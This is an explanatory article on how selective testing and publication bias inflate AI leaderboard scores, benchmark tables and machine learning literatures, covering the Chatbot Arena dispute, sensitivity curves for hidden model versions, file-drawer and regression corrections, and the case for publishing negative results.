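Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena, then Arena) ranks language models by public vote. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The operators turn the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which a language model's chance of beating another depends only on the difference between their scores. A 50-point lead means winning about 57% of votes, and a 100-point lead means winning 64%.

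The calculation assumes that a model's votes are a fair sample of its performance, which is false if the developer has picked the luckiest of many samples. To measure how often developers could do this, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, collected 5,864 matches between January and March 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had made them. They traced 27 private models to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, ten to Google and seven to Amazon, and found 16 more from Meta on the leaderboard for models that read images. A model can be wrong about who made it, so the counts are approximate, but the operators did not dispute them in their reply.

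Singh and colleagues then simulated a developer that tests several versions and keeps the best. They report a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in their summary of findings, but about 50 points from 20 versions in the main text and an appendix. These figures can't both be right for the same simulation, since testing more versions should give a larger gain. The 100-point figure is probably left over from an earlier draft.

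Both numbers depend on how much the simulated versions' scores vary. A gain of 100 points from ten versions requires a standard deviation of about 65 points, and a gain of 50 points from 20 versions requires about 27. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the researchers had chosen this spread arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive.

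The two sides' figures differ mostly because LMArena's 11-point estimate covers only luck, while the 50-point gain also includes real differences between versions. With 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of about 6.3 points, so the best of 50 identical versions would score about 14 points too high, close to LMArena's estimate. If the total spread is 27 points, random error accounts for about 6% of the variance, so about 3 of the 50 points are luck and the other 47 come from finding a version that voters prefer.

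A reader who wants to know how much voters like the listed model should therefore subtract only a few points from its score. But a company that can choose from 27 versions has an advantage over one that submits a single model, which matters when comparing companies. Singh and colleagues showed in a simulation that a company can rank higher this way even if its models are weaker on average.

A version that does better on the Arena may also be no better elsewhere. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model with different proportions of Arena data. The copy trained with no Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons against a Llama model on a set of Arena prompts, and the copy trained with 70% Arena data won 49.9%. The score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell slightly from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena replied that the comparison used 500 fixed prompts and a language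 model as judge, so it did not measure Arena scores directly. That is a fair objection to the size of the gain, but the experiment still suggests that developers can train a model for this kind of prompt without improving it much in general.

### The real submissions and the dispute over them

Singh and colleagues also submitted models of their own. Two identical copies of one model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena pointed out that the margins of error overlapped. If those margins are 95% intervals, each score has a standard error of about 11 points, and two identical models would typically differ by about 12. A gap of 17 is unremarkable, but it shows that luck alone can move a model several places.

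Two versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models ranked between them. The gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so the two versions' true scores probably differed. A developer choosing between the two would have gained partly from luck and partly from learning which one voters preferred.

Eight of the 13 researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company with models on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and explained that they began the study after noticing that Cohere's model appeared in fewer matches than its competitors. The leaderboard's operators also had an interest in the dispute, because their reputation was at stake. They replied that any developer could test as many private versions as the site had room for, and that since January 2025 they had helped test nine unreleased models for Cohere, more than they had for OpenAI or xAI. They denied having an unstated policy,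 because they had published rules on unreleased models in March 2024. But in the same reply they promised to state explicitly that developers may test several versions, which suggests that the earlier rules had not made this clear.

### What the Arena has changed

Singh and colleagues asked the operators to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, and to limit private versions, for example to three per company at a time. The operators instead chose to label scores. According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025), since September 2025 a model that its developer tested anonymously before release has carried a "preliminary" tag until it collects enough new votes.

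New votes help because they are independent of the choice of version. If a developer picks the best of 27 identical versions after 3,000 votes each, the score is about 13 points too high. If the operators then add 2,000 new votes to the old ones, the excess falls to about 8 points. If they count only the new votes, the excess disappears. Arena does not specify how many new votes are enough or whether the old ones still count.

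Arena's policy of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still allows developers to test several versions of a model, see the results privately and withdraw a version. It sets no fixed cap on the number of versions and does not require anyone to disclose how many were tried. A newer text of the policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these rules. Outsiders therefore still have to judge the scores without knowing how many versions each developer tried.

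### How many hidden attempts a lead could survive

Yang and Chen offer a way to do this. They ask how many hidden versions a developer could have tried before its published lead stopped being convincing. (The idea resembles Rosenthal's file-drawer number, which asks how many unseen null results would overturn a finding.)

The method starts by dividing one model's lead over a rival from another developer by the standard error of that lead. For a test with fixed questions, both the lead and its standard error are calculated from the two models' answers to each question. If the leading model's developer had only one version, a lead of 1.64 standard errors would pass the usual one-sided test at the 5% level.

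The next step is to assume that the developer tried k versions and that the scores of any two versions have at least a certain correlation. Yang and Chen then take the worst case, in which every version is exactly as good as the rival. Weaker versions would be less likely to produce a false lead, and a better version would make the developer's claim true.

They then calculate the chance that the best of the k versions would lead by at least the observed amount. They first hold fixed the shared error, which includes the error in the rival's score and affects every version's lead equally. The remaining errors are independent, so the chance that all k leads stay below the observed one is the chance that a single lead does, raised to the power k. They average this over the possible values of the shared error and subtract the result from 1 to get the chance of a false lead.

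If that chance is 5% or less, the lead survives k hidden versions. The final step is to find the largest k that the lead survives at each of several correlations, which gives a *sensitivity curve*.

If 27 versions have a correlation of 0.56 with each other and 0.5 with the rival, a lead must reach 2.68 standard errors instead of 1.64. The Bonferroni correction, a standard adjustment that works for any correlation, would require 2.90. The new method is less strict, but only if the reader can justify the correlation.

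The Open LLM Leaderboard scored models on fixed sets of questions. Its top-ranked model scored about one percentage point, or 2.61 standard errors, higher than the best model from another developer.

| Lowest correlation between any two versions | Hidden versions the lead survives | With allowance for estimation error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 13 | 7 |
| 0.56 | 17 | 8 |
| 0.71 | 30 | 11 |
| 0.86 | 165 | 30 |

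The last column is more cautious because it allows for errors in Yang and Chen's estimates of the lead's standard error and the correlation between the two listed models. Selection could have distorted both estimates, which came from the public data. At a correlation of 0.56, the lead is convincing if the developer tried five versions but not if it tried 20.

### The assumptions behind the curve

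The curve requires the lowest correlation between any two versions, not the average. With 26 near-copies and one very different version, the average correlation would be high, but the different version would still give the developer another chance at a lucky score.

The method also assumes that the errors are roughly normal, that the rival is fixed in advance, and that the developer chose its set of versions before seeing any scores. Yang and Chen checked the normal approximation on the leading claims and found that it worked well. They also extended the method to versions whose scores vary by different amounts, which makes the requirements stricter.

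The least realistic assumption is that developers settle on the versions in advance. They often look at a score, change the model and test it again, and the method then gives no guarantee. This assumption probably fails on the Arena, because the operators share conversations from private tests to help developers improve their models.

### Using the correlation of the ranked score

Yang and Chen show that the most obvious way to measure the correlation between two versions, pooling all the questions and checking how often both get the same ones right, can give the wrong answer. They trained five versions of a small model and tested them on MMLU (14,042 questions) and GSM8K (1,319 grade-school math problems). With all the questions pooled, the typical correlation between two versions was about 0.90.

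The Open LLM Leaderboard ranks models by the plain average of their benchmark scores, so a small benchmark counts as much as a large one. A score based on fewer questions is noisier, and GSM8K contributed 91% of the variance in the average of GSM8K and MMLU scores. The versions' results had a correlation of 0.40 on GSM8K and 0.94 on MMLU. Weighting these correlations by each benchmark's share of the variance gives 0.91 × 0.40 + 0.09 × 0.94, or about 0.45, close to the 0.46 that Yang and Chen calculated for the ranked score.

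With 27 versions, the best score is about 0.6 standard errors too high if the correlation is 0.90, and about 1.5 if it is 0.46.

Even for the ranked score, the correlation between versions depends on what is treated as random. The 0.46 treats the individual questions as a random sample and the subjects as fixed. When Yang and Chen instead treated MMLU's 57 subjects as the random sample, the correlation rose to 0.92, because the versions had similar strengths and weaknesses across subjects. The 0.46 is suited to judging whether a lead would hold on new questions about the same subjects, and the 0.92 to judging whether it would also hold on other subjects. Treating subjects as the sample did not make the top model's lead hold up. It also made the model's score more closely correlated with its rival's, which raised the correlation between versions needed for the lead to survive 27 attempts from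 0.69 to 0.86.

Training methods also affect the correlation. It was typically 0.42 to 0.58 in five groups of versions that Yang and Chen trained on example answers, but 0.81 in a group trained on preferences between answers. On Chatbot Arena, they found correlations close to zero between the scores of models from the same company, probably because each model collects its own votes. Luck therefore helps a developer more there than on a fixed test, and the figure of 2.0 standard errors for 27 independent versions is reasonable for Chatbot Arena.

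### Most neighbouring ranks are too close to call

Yang and Chen applied the method to 394 pairs of neighbouring models from different developers on the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, using 395 models and 28,659 questions. In 391 of the pairs, the higher-ranked model's lead was too small to pass even the uncorrected test. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors. Hidden selection hardly matters for these pairs, because ordinary random error is enough to make the order unreliable.

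Only the leads of the top three models passed the uncorrected test. The first and third models' leads no longer passed after allowing for 27 hidden versions with a correlation of 0.56. The second model was too similar to its rival for the method to handle the pair, but its lead of 3.26 standard errors passed the Bonferroni correction. On the leaderboard's second version, the fourth-ranked model led by 3.01 standard errors and passed every test.

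Despite these results, the ranking can still help readers compare models that are far apart. Neighbours on a list of 395 models are bound to be close, but twenty gaps of 0.17 standard errors add up to about 3.4, so a model 20 places higher may well be better. Readers can treat neighbouring ranks as ties and look for larger differences.

### What the curve cannot tell

A sensitivity curve can't show how many versions a developer tried. Yang and Chen use 27 as a reference because Singh and colleagues documented that number at Meta, on a different leaderboard. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, organisations publicly submitted an average of six models each, and 3.2% submitted at least 27, but a developer could have tried any number of others in private.

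The correlation between the hidden versions is also unknown. In 12 groups of related public models, the lowest correlation between any two members ranged from 0.57 to 0.79. Under the cautious calculation, the top model's lead remains convincing after allowing for 27 versions only if their correlation is at least 0.85. The lead is therefore doubtful if the developer did try 27, though private versions could be more alike than public ones.

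The test shows only whether luck could explain a lead, so a lead that fails may still be real. Correcting for the number of attempts also cannot detect whether a model trained on the test questions, so such a model's lead can still pass.

A leaderboard's operators can find out much more than readers can. Yang and Chen suggest that operators ask developers how many versions they considered and request a record showing that they fixed this set before receiving any feedback. The declared number is hard to verify, so it is better to test the chosen version again on new questions. Luck on the old questions doesn't carry over, so the new score is a fair estimate no matter how many versions the developer tried.

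### Reading a developer's benchmark table

A company releasing a model usually publishes a table comparing it with competitors on several benchmarks. The company chooses the benchmarks, versions and settings, so it has more room to select favourable results than it would on a leaderboard. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, warn that developers can highlight the tasks that favour them and give the impression that their model is strong overall.

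Readers should first ask which benchmarks are missing. Leaving out weak results inflates a model's lead, just as dropping datasets does in a paper. The best places to look for missing benchmarks are the company's table for its previous model, competitors' tables and independent evaluations. A company may have dropped a benchmark because every leading model now scores close to 100%, but if competitors still report it, readers should look into why it was dropped.

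It also helps to check who paid for a benchmark. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes how OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, and used it to promote its o3 model. OpenAI and Epoch AI, which created the test, had agreed to keep the funding secret until o3 was announced.

The next check is whether every score came from the same version of a model, and whether the public can use it. Branford and Kraft quote Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, who said that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. If one version scores 80 on coding and 60 on conversation, and another scores 70 and 75, a table that shows 80 and 75 reports a combination that neither version achieved.

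Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the listed Llama 4 Maverick was a customised model, optimised for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). They then added the publicly downloadable version separately. Arena now removes a model it listed before public release if the released version is different.

Settings can affect a score as much as the model version does, so a table should state how long the model could reason, which tools it could use and how many attempts it had at each question. If a model has an independent 60% chance of solving each problem on each attempt, counting a problem as solved when any of four attempts succeeds raises the expected score from 60% to 97%. Real gains are smaller because models fail some problems every time, but a score from four attempts still isn't comparable with a competitor's score from one. Competitors' scores may also come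 from their own reports, with different settings.

The last question is how many runs the company made, and whether the table shows the average or the best. Averaging runs doesn't remove the error that comes from testing on a small set of questions. On a benchmark of 500 questions, a model that scores 60% has a standard error of about 2.2 points from the choice of questions alone. If its score has a correlation of 0.5 with a competitor's, the difference between them also has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so a 2-point lead could easily be luck.

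Developers often leave some of these questions unanswered. Readers should then, where possible, use results from an independent evaluator that ran all the models with the same settings.

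## Estimating what was never published and correcting for it

Leaderboard operators could ask each developer how many versions it tried, but nobody keeps a similar count for research papers. A reader who wants to correct for unpublished results therefore has to infer them from the published ones. Statisticians have several methods for this, all of which depend on assumptions about which results go unpublished.

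### Where the missing results go

The clearest evidence comes from social science, where Time-sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences (TESS) had a complete list of the survey experiments it ran for researchers who won its grants. Annie Franco, Neil Malhotra and Gabor Simonovits traced what happened to 221 of the 249 studies TESS ran between 2002 and 2012, and asked the researchers what they had found. Stanford GSB's *Neil Malhotra* (2014) gives the figures.

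| Result, as the researchers saw it | Share of studies | Never written up | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (most hypotheses held up) | 41% | 4% | just over 60% |
| Mixed | 37% | 12% | 50% |
| Null (few or none held up) | 22% | 65% | 20% |

Null results were 22% of the studies but only about 9% of the published ones. Most of the missing null results were lost before any reviewer saw the work. Among studies that were written up, about 57% of the null ones (20% / 35%) and 63% of the strong ones (60% / 96%) were published. Only about 17 null studies were written up, so the true gap between these rates could be larger. Researchers also probably wrote up their most interesting null results.

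Of 26 researchers who explained why they had dropped a null result, 15 assumed nobody else would find it interesting and nine had moved on to other experiments. The other two eventually published papers that supported their original hypotheses with different evidence.

The problem is probably worse outside TESS, which checks in advance that each study is large enough to test its hypothesis. In Scientific American's *Social Sciences Suffer from Severe Publication Bias*, Daniele Fanelli, who studies publication bias, says the study of TESS experiments very likely understates the true extent. A failed idea in machine learning may have taken only an afternoon to test, which leaves even less reason to write it up.

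In 2015 a group of medical statisticians tried to collect unpublished work on whether random forests, which combine many decision trees, can reveal which pairs of variables interact. They emailed 67 researchers who might have tried this, and 28 replied. They could not calculate a rate from the replies because it was unclear what to count. A method can do well on one measure and badly on another, a failure may appear as one line in a paper about something else, and a researcher may give up after a few disappointing runs. Instead, the group defined publication bias as present when, among sound tests of sensible ideas, the successful ones are more likely to be published.

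Other results are written up and then rejected. *Ten Simple Rules for Reducing Overoptimistic Reporting in Methodological Computational Research* argues that journals push authors to exaggerate by rejecting sound studies when the new method is not vastly better than existing ones. *Machine learning for medical imaging* makes a similar point about the demand for novelty and record scores. It cites a comparison of 179 classifiers on 121 datasets that found no statistically significant differences between the top methods.

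Companies also hold results back. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on certain papers and required several approvals before publication (*Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge*, 2025). The newspaper cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists (The Next Web, *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). Researchers said the company had held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models (Sherwood News, *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*).

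Outside evaluators could fill some of the gap, but Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators publish. Two people familiar with the discussions told Reuters this and said the companies feared losing trade secrets. Both companies had recently said in public that evaluators should have editorial independence. A third person said that what the companies regard as trade secrets can overlap with information about a model's risks. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical chemistry, suggests that buyers' failed evaluations of commercial systems may also go unpublished, though it does not measure how often.

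An embargo that protects a competitive advantage hides methods that work very well. The statistical tests below assume that missing results are disappointing, which is reasonable for university research but less so for large AI companies.

### The file-drawer number

The psychologist Robert Rosenthal asked in 1979 how many unpublished null results it would take to overturn a finding. A study's Z value is its result divided by its standard error. To combine *k* studies, we add their Z values and divide by √*k*. A combined value above 1.645 is significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test.

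Suppose that researchers' file drawers also hold X studies whose Z values average zero. They add nothing to the sum, but the divisor grows to √(*k* + X). Setting the combined value equal to 1.645 and solving for X gives

X = (sum of Z)² / 2.706 − *k*,

where 2.706 is 1.645 squared. For ten studies with Z = 2, the sum is 20, and X = 400 / 2.706 − 10, or about 138. Rosenthal suggested treating a finding as safe if X is greater than 5*k* + 10, which is 60 here, so this finding passes easily.

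But the number is too reassuring. If the method is worthless and the unpublished studies are all those with Z values below 1.645, their Z values average about −0.11 instead of zero, because the studies with the highest values were published. About 59 hidden studies are then enough.

A worthless method would also easily produce that many unpublished results. One in twenty of its tests would pass the 5% cut-off by luck, so about 200 tests would yield ten significant results and leave 190 unpublished. Those ten would have an average Z of 2.06, almost exactly the average in the example. It would be hard to believe that 190 trials of one drug had been hidden in medicine, but a single machine learning laboratory can run that many experiments in a week, as the private testing of leaderboard models suggests.

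The file-drawer number also concerns only whether a gain exists, while readers usually want to know whether it is large enough to matter. Suppose 20 papers each have Z = 2 and report an average gain of 1.5 points, and the method must gain at least 1 point to be worth using. It would take about 571 hidden null results to make the combined finding statistically insignificant, but only ten hidden papers with no gain to bring the average down to 1 point (30 points over 30 papers).

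### Too many positive results

Another test compares the number of significant results with the number that studies of that size should produce. If the ten studies above measure a real effect with an average Z of 2, each has about a 64% chance of a Z above 1.645. We would expect six or seven significant results, and the chance of getting ten out of ten is about 1%. The studies therefore fail this test, although they passed Rosenthal's. Pan and colleagues used the same reasoning on the Chinese genetic studies.

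The test is lenient because it estimates the effect size from published studies, and selection inflates that estimate. It also has little power when there are few studies. In this example, three significant results out of three would occur 26% of the time.

The main difficulty is that the test requires each study's chance of success, which depends on its standard error. The percentage of studies that succeeded is not enough to show selection. Nearly every paper in the fluid-equation review claimed to beat the standard method, but that would also happen without selection if the new methods were truly a hundred times faster.

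### Funnel plots and Egger's regression

A *funnel plot* shows each study as a point, with its result on the horizontal axis and its standard error on the vertical axis, so that the most precise studies are at the top. Without selection, the points scatter evenly around the true value and spread out towards the bottom, forming an upside-down funnel. If small studies with poor results are missing, one bottom corner of the funnel is empty.

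*Egger's regression*, named after the Matthias Egger who led the comparison of German and English trials, replaces the visual judgement with a calculation. It fits a straight line to each study's Z value against its precision, which is 1 divided by the standard error:

Z = *a* + *b* × (1 / standard error).

A study with almost no precision should have a Z value near zero on average, so the intercept *a* should be near zero too. If it is well above zero, the small studies are reporting suspiciously large effects. Multiplying both sides by the standard error gives

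result = *b* + *a* × standard error,

so *a* is also the amount by which results grow as studies become less precise.

The usual advice is to use a funnel plot only with at least ten studies, and the studies must differ in precision. If every paper tests on the same benchmark with three seeds, the points lie at about the same height and there is no funnel to inspect. A funnel can also be uneven without selection, because small studies may have truly larger effects, for example if researchers with small datasets choose problems where the method helps most.

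Accuracy scores cause a further problem because their standard error depends on the score itself. For an accuracy *p* measured on *n* examples, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*), which shrinks as *p* approaches 100%. On 100 examples, it is 4.9 points for a model that scores 60% and 3 points for one that scores 90%. High scores therefore look more precise than low ones, which can hide the pattern the test is meant to detect.

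### Correcting with a regression line

The second form of Egger's equation also provides a correction. At a standard error of zero, the line gives *b*, an estimate of what a perfectly precise study would find. Selection should barely affect such a study, because its result does not depend on luck.

To see how well this works, suppose teams publish only gains larger than 1.645 standard errors, and equal numbers of papers appear at each of three levels of precision.

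| Standard error (points) | Average published gain if the method is worthless | Average published gain if the true gain is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.06 | 2.14 |
| 0.5 | 1.03 | 1.12 |
| 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.65 |

An ordinary meta-analysis weights each study by 1 divided by its squared standard error. The next table compares its average with two corrected estimates that use the same weights. The first comes from the straight line described above. The second comes from a line fitted against the *squared* standard error, which many meta-analysts prefer when the effect is real.

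| Estimate | Worthless method | True gain of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Line against the standard error | 0 | 0.15 |
| Line against the squared standard error | 0.44 | 0.57 |

The first line is exactly right for the worthless method but removes most of the other method's real gain. The second is nearly right for the method with the real gain but gives an estimate of 0.44 points for the worthless one. A common rule is to test for an effect with the first line and, if the test finds one, estimate its size with the second. With noisy data, an estimate of 0.15 would often fail the test, and the reader would wrongly conclude that the method does nothing.

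Both estimates are better reported as ranges, here 0 to 0.44 and 0.15 to 0.57. Each range includes the true value, but the two overlap so much that they barely separate the methods. A few precise studies would help far more than a better formula, because at a standard error of 0.1 the average published gain for the second method would be 0.50, with almost no bias to correct.

### Why these methods seldom suit machine learning papers

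Most machine learning papers, like most of those in the routing review, don't report the standard errors that these methods need. Researchers often calculate the ones they do report from cross-validation, which trains and tests a model on different splits of one dataset. The splits share most of their training data, so their scores are not independent and the standard errors come out too small.

The results are also hard to put on one scale. The routing papers used 228 named benchmarks and 81 measures, and each paper chose its own baselines. Mai and colleagues therefore judged that funnel plots did not apply. They instead counted how many papers reported an improvement and compared papers from a named journal or conference with preprints to look for publication bias.

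Of the papers with a venue, 78.8% reported better quality, compared with 73.5% of the preprints. After adjustment for year and type of routing, papers that claimed better quality had about a third higher odds of having a venue (odds ratio 1.33, 95% interval 1.08 to 1.63). Claims of lower computing cost (odds ratio 0.97) and lower latency (0.99) made no clear difference. This pattern would fit if reviewers reward higher scores more than savings.

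Better methods may also be more likely to be accepted, which would produce the same gap without any bias. The comparison can detect only selection between the preprint and the venue. If machine learning resembles the TESS studies, most of the missing results never became preprints, so the true bias could be much larger than a five-point gap suggests.

Results missing from published papers are easier to deal with than unpublished studies, because the reader can count them. Take "soft" routers, which blend the outputs of several components instead of choosing one. Among soft-router papers that reported computing use, 43% claimed a saving, but 47% of all soft-router papers did not report it. Mai and colleagues calculated that the share with a saving would be 22% if none of the non-reporting papers had achieved one. If all of them had, it would be 69%. For routers that make a single choice, the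 corresponding limits are 43% and 62%. The ranges overlap, so the papers don't show which kind saves computing more often. This approach assumes nothing about why the results are missing, but it doesn't work for unpublished studies, because their number is unknown.

### Accuracy that falls as studies grow

Studies that apply machine learning to medical data often differ greatly in sample size, which can be used in place of the standard error. Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2024) used it this way in *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science* for models that distinguish patients from healthy people using brain scans, speech or other data.

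A model trained on more data should become more accurate, or at least no worse, but in the published studies accuracy falls as the sample grows. Of the 31 studies of Alzheimer's disease from brain scans that Saidi and colleagues list, four reported 100% accuracy, and none of those four had more than 60 participants. The largest study, with 448 participants, reported 72%.

They explain this with a model of how a published accuracy comes about. For a study with *n* participants, the accuracy that a team measures is

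A + α*n*^β + ζ/√*n* + noise.

The first two terms are the *learning curve*, the true accuracy of a model trained on *n* examples. A is the limit it approaches with unlimited data. Both α and β are negative, so the second term lowers accuracy by less as *n* grows. The third term is *overfitting* to the test data, which happens when teams try many versions on the same test set and end up with one that fits the peculiarities of that set. The noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of *c*/√*n*. A team publishes only if its measured accuracy is above a threshold.

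One of their simulated problems uses A = 0.78, α = −1.24, β = −0.76, ζ = 0.45 and *c* = 0.50. For a study with 100 participants, the penalty is 1.24 × 100^−0.76 = 0.037, so the true accuracy is 0.743. Overfitting adds 0.45 / 10 = 0.045, which brings the average measured accuracy to 0.788. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.05. With an illustrative publication threshold of 0.80, about 40% of teams get a publishable result, and those results average 0.836.

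| Participants | True accuracy | Average measured accuracy | Share of teams that publish | Average published accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.673 | 0.763 | 35% | 0.868 |
| 100 | 0.743 | 0.788 | 40% | 0.836 |
| 400 | 0.767 | 0.789 | 34% | 0.817 |
| 1,000 | 0.773 | 0.788 | 22% | 0.809 |

As the number of participants grows from 100 to 1,000, true accuracy rises by three points while published accuracy falls by almost three. Overfitting alone would make the results look flat over this range, and selection makes them decline. Published accuracy is about nine points too high at 100 participants and less than four points too high at 1,000.

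A fixed threshold is a simplification. With the threshold at 0.80 and the limit at 0.78, published accuracy would stay above 0.80 no matter how large the studies became. Saidi and colleagues let the threshold fall as studies grow, because researchers are more willing to publish a large study with a modest result. Published accuracy then falls faster and eventually approaches the true accuracy.

### Working backwards from the published scores

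To correct a literature, Saidi and colleagues use this model to work backward from published accuracies. The average published accuracy at a given size equals the average measured accuracy plus *c*/√*n* times a selection factor. That factor is the height of the normal curve at the threshold divided by the area under the curve beyond the threshold. The same ratio gave the 1.5-point gain for one hundred teams testing a worthless method.

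Many combinations of learning curve, overfitting and selection would give the same average, so the method also uses the spread of the results, which selection narrows by cutting off the low scores. At 100 participants in the example, the standard deviation is 0.050 among all teams and 0.028 among those that publish. The method takes the lowest published accuracy around each study size as the threshold and searches for the five parameters that best reproduce both the averages and the spreads. It then drops the overfitting and selection terms, leaving the learning curve.

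The method's estimate was close to the true curve when the team simulated data from the model itself, which mainly shows that the search works. In a second, more demanding simulation, twenty imaginary teams made the common mistake of choosing variables using all the data, including the test data, and reported only scores above a cut-off. The estimated curve was again close to the true one.

The team's proof that the curve can be recovered assumes many results at each sample size, but real literatures have far fewer. The 17 brain-scan studies of autism, for example, have 16 different sample sizes, so there is almost never more than one study from which to estimate the average, spread and threshold at a given size.

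### Corrected estimates and later large studies

Saidi and colleagues compared their estimates of the limit A with the accuracy of large studies published after the reviews that supplied their data.

| Diagnosis from brain scans | Estimated limit (95% interval) | Later large study | Its sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.88 (0.84 to 0.96) | 0.91 | 85,721 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.73 (0.70 to 0.81) | 0.80 | 1,100 |
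| Autism | 0.87 (0.80 to 0.93) | 0.75 | 1,026 |

They count the first two as agreement because the later results fall within the intervals. This is generous for schizophrenia, because the limit is supposed to be the best result achievable with any amount of data, and the later result was seven points above the estimate. Either the correction removed too much or the later result is also inflated.

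The autism estimate is 12 percentage points too high, and its interval excludes the later result. The correction is the more likely cause, although a better model might have done better on the large dataset, as Saidi and colleagues suggest. The 17 published accuracies average 0.87, the same as the corrected limit. Two of the larger studies, with 252 and 640 participants, reported 0.91 and 0.90, so there was little decline with size for the method to detect. The team also discarded roughly the lowest tenth of results as outliers, probably including a study of 280 people that reported 0.70, the closest to the later result.

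Their supplement contains a second autism estimate of 0.72 (interval 0.65 to 0.77), based on a different review that covered several kinds of data. Its interval does not overlap with that of the first estimate. The difference in data may explain some of the gap, but a reader who had only one of the estimates would not suspect that the other could be so different.

For attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, the corrected limit is 0.59 (0.50 to 0.68), compared with an average of 0.76 in the 20 studies listed. If that is right, brain scans may be almost useless for this diagnosis, since guessing would score 0.50 with equal groups. The largest study, with 1,177 participants, reported 0.90, but others with 929 and 776 reported 0.54 and 0.55. Differences this big between large studies can't come from noise, so at least one of the studies has a problem that a correction based on sample size can't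 remove.

The model assumes that every study in a field lies on one learning curve and that overfitting shrinks as studies grow. Saidi and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 journal version that the second assumption can fail. For example, a variable that gives away the diagnosis inflates accuracy at any sample size. Such problems, known as *leakage*, are common. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, found reports of it in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. Larger studies may also face a harder task, because they often combine patients and scanners from several hospitals. Some of the fall in accuracy as studies grow would then be real.

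The corrected estimates are therefore useful as a warning but not as a replacement for the published figures. A reader who sees accuracy fall as study size grows can instead give most weight to the largest studies, after checking them for leakage. In the worked example, this would cut the error from nine points to under four without any modelling.

### What no correction can recover

Every correction described here needs studies that differ in size or precision. In a typical machine learning literature, dozens of papers test on the same benchmark with one run each, so the studies vary too little to fit a line. Rerunning the method and its baselines on new data is then the only reliable way to measure the gain.

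Corrections also can't remove an error that all the studies share. If every paper compares its method with a baseline that is 2 points too weak, even a perfectly precise study would make that mistake, so the regression would still overestimate the improvement by 2 points. Leakage in a popular dataset causes the same problem.

These corrections also can't account for successes that companies keep secret. Correcting for missing failures lowers the estimate, which may be the wrong direction if the best versions of a method are also missing. We can't tell from the published papers whether missing failures or missing successes are more common.

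Finally, a corrected average may lower the expected gain from 1.5 points to 0.5, but it doesn't show which datasets the method failed on, which settings the teams tried, or whether the idea was wrong or the code had a bug. A team about to repeat a failed experiment needs those details, and can get them only if the people who ran it first report them.

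## Publishing negative results and reviewing without regard to outcome

In *Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (2024), Karl, Kemeter and colleagues argue that the field should encourage researchers to publish negative results. They admit that reviewers have rejected some of their own papers for uncompetitive results, so they have a stake in the question.

### The case for publishing failures

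Karl and colleagues distinguish two kinds of negative result. In the first, a new method fails to beat existing ones. In the second, an established method does worse than expected, for example when a replication fails. Conferences already publish the second kind more often, and it has led to important work. In 1994 Bengio and colleagues described the problem of vanishing gradients, in which the training signal fades as it passes back through a long sequence. Three years later, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber designed a new kind of network, the LSTM, to avoid it.

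Their main argument is that hidden failures waste effort, because other teams try the same idea without knowing it has failed. They don't estimate how often this happens in machine learning.

They also argue that the preference for positive results gives researchers bad incentives. A careful comparison of existing methods is less likely to be published than a new method, and pursuing a risky idea is less likely to lead to a publication than making a small improvement. High scores don't guarantee useful research. They cite a review that found 2,212 studies on using machine learning to detect COVID-19 or predict its course, examined the 62 most promising, and judged none of their models fit for clinical use.

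Researchers may still have good reasons not to share negative results. Karl and colleagues cite a game-theory model by Bobtcheff and co-authors in which competing researchers prefer to share failures only if the competition is not too fierce. University groups may often meet that condition, but companies racing to release the best model probably don't.

### When a failure is informative

The strongest objection to publishing negative results is that a failure may reflect only poor tuning or a bug in the code. There are also far more ideas that don't work than anyone would want to read about.

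Karl and colleagues reply that positive results have the same weakness, since a gain may come from a lucky setting or a convenient dataset. This is only partly right. Winning one fair comparison shows that a method can work, whereas failing with 50 settings doesn't rule out success with the 51st. Most bugs also lower scores, although data leakage raises them.

Readers learn much more from some failures than from others. How much they learn depends on how likely the idea was to work and on the test's *power*, its chance of detecting a real gain. Suppose the test wrongly finds a gain for 5% of ideas that don't work.

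| Chance that the idea works, before the test | After it fails a test with 30% power | After it fails a test with 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 42% | 10% |

For example, if 100 ideas each have a 50% chance of working, about 50 will work, and a test with 90% power will miss 5 of them. With a 5% false positive rate, the test will also correctly find no gain for 47.5 of the 50 that don't work. Only 5 of the 52.5 ideas that fail the test actually work, so a failure lowers the chance that an idea works from 50% to about 10%. Readers learn a lot from such a failure, but very little when a long shot fails or the test is weak.

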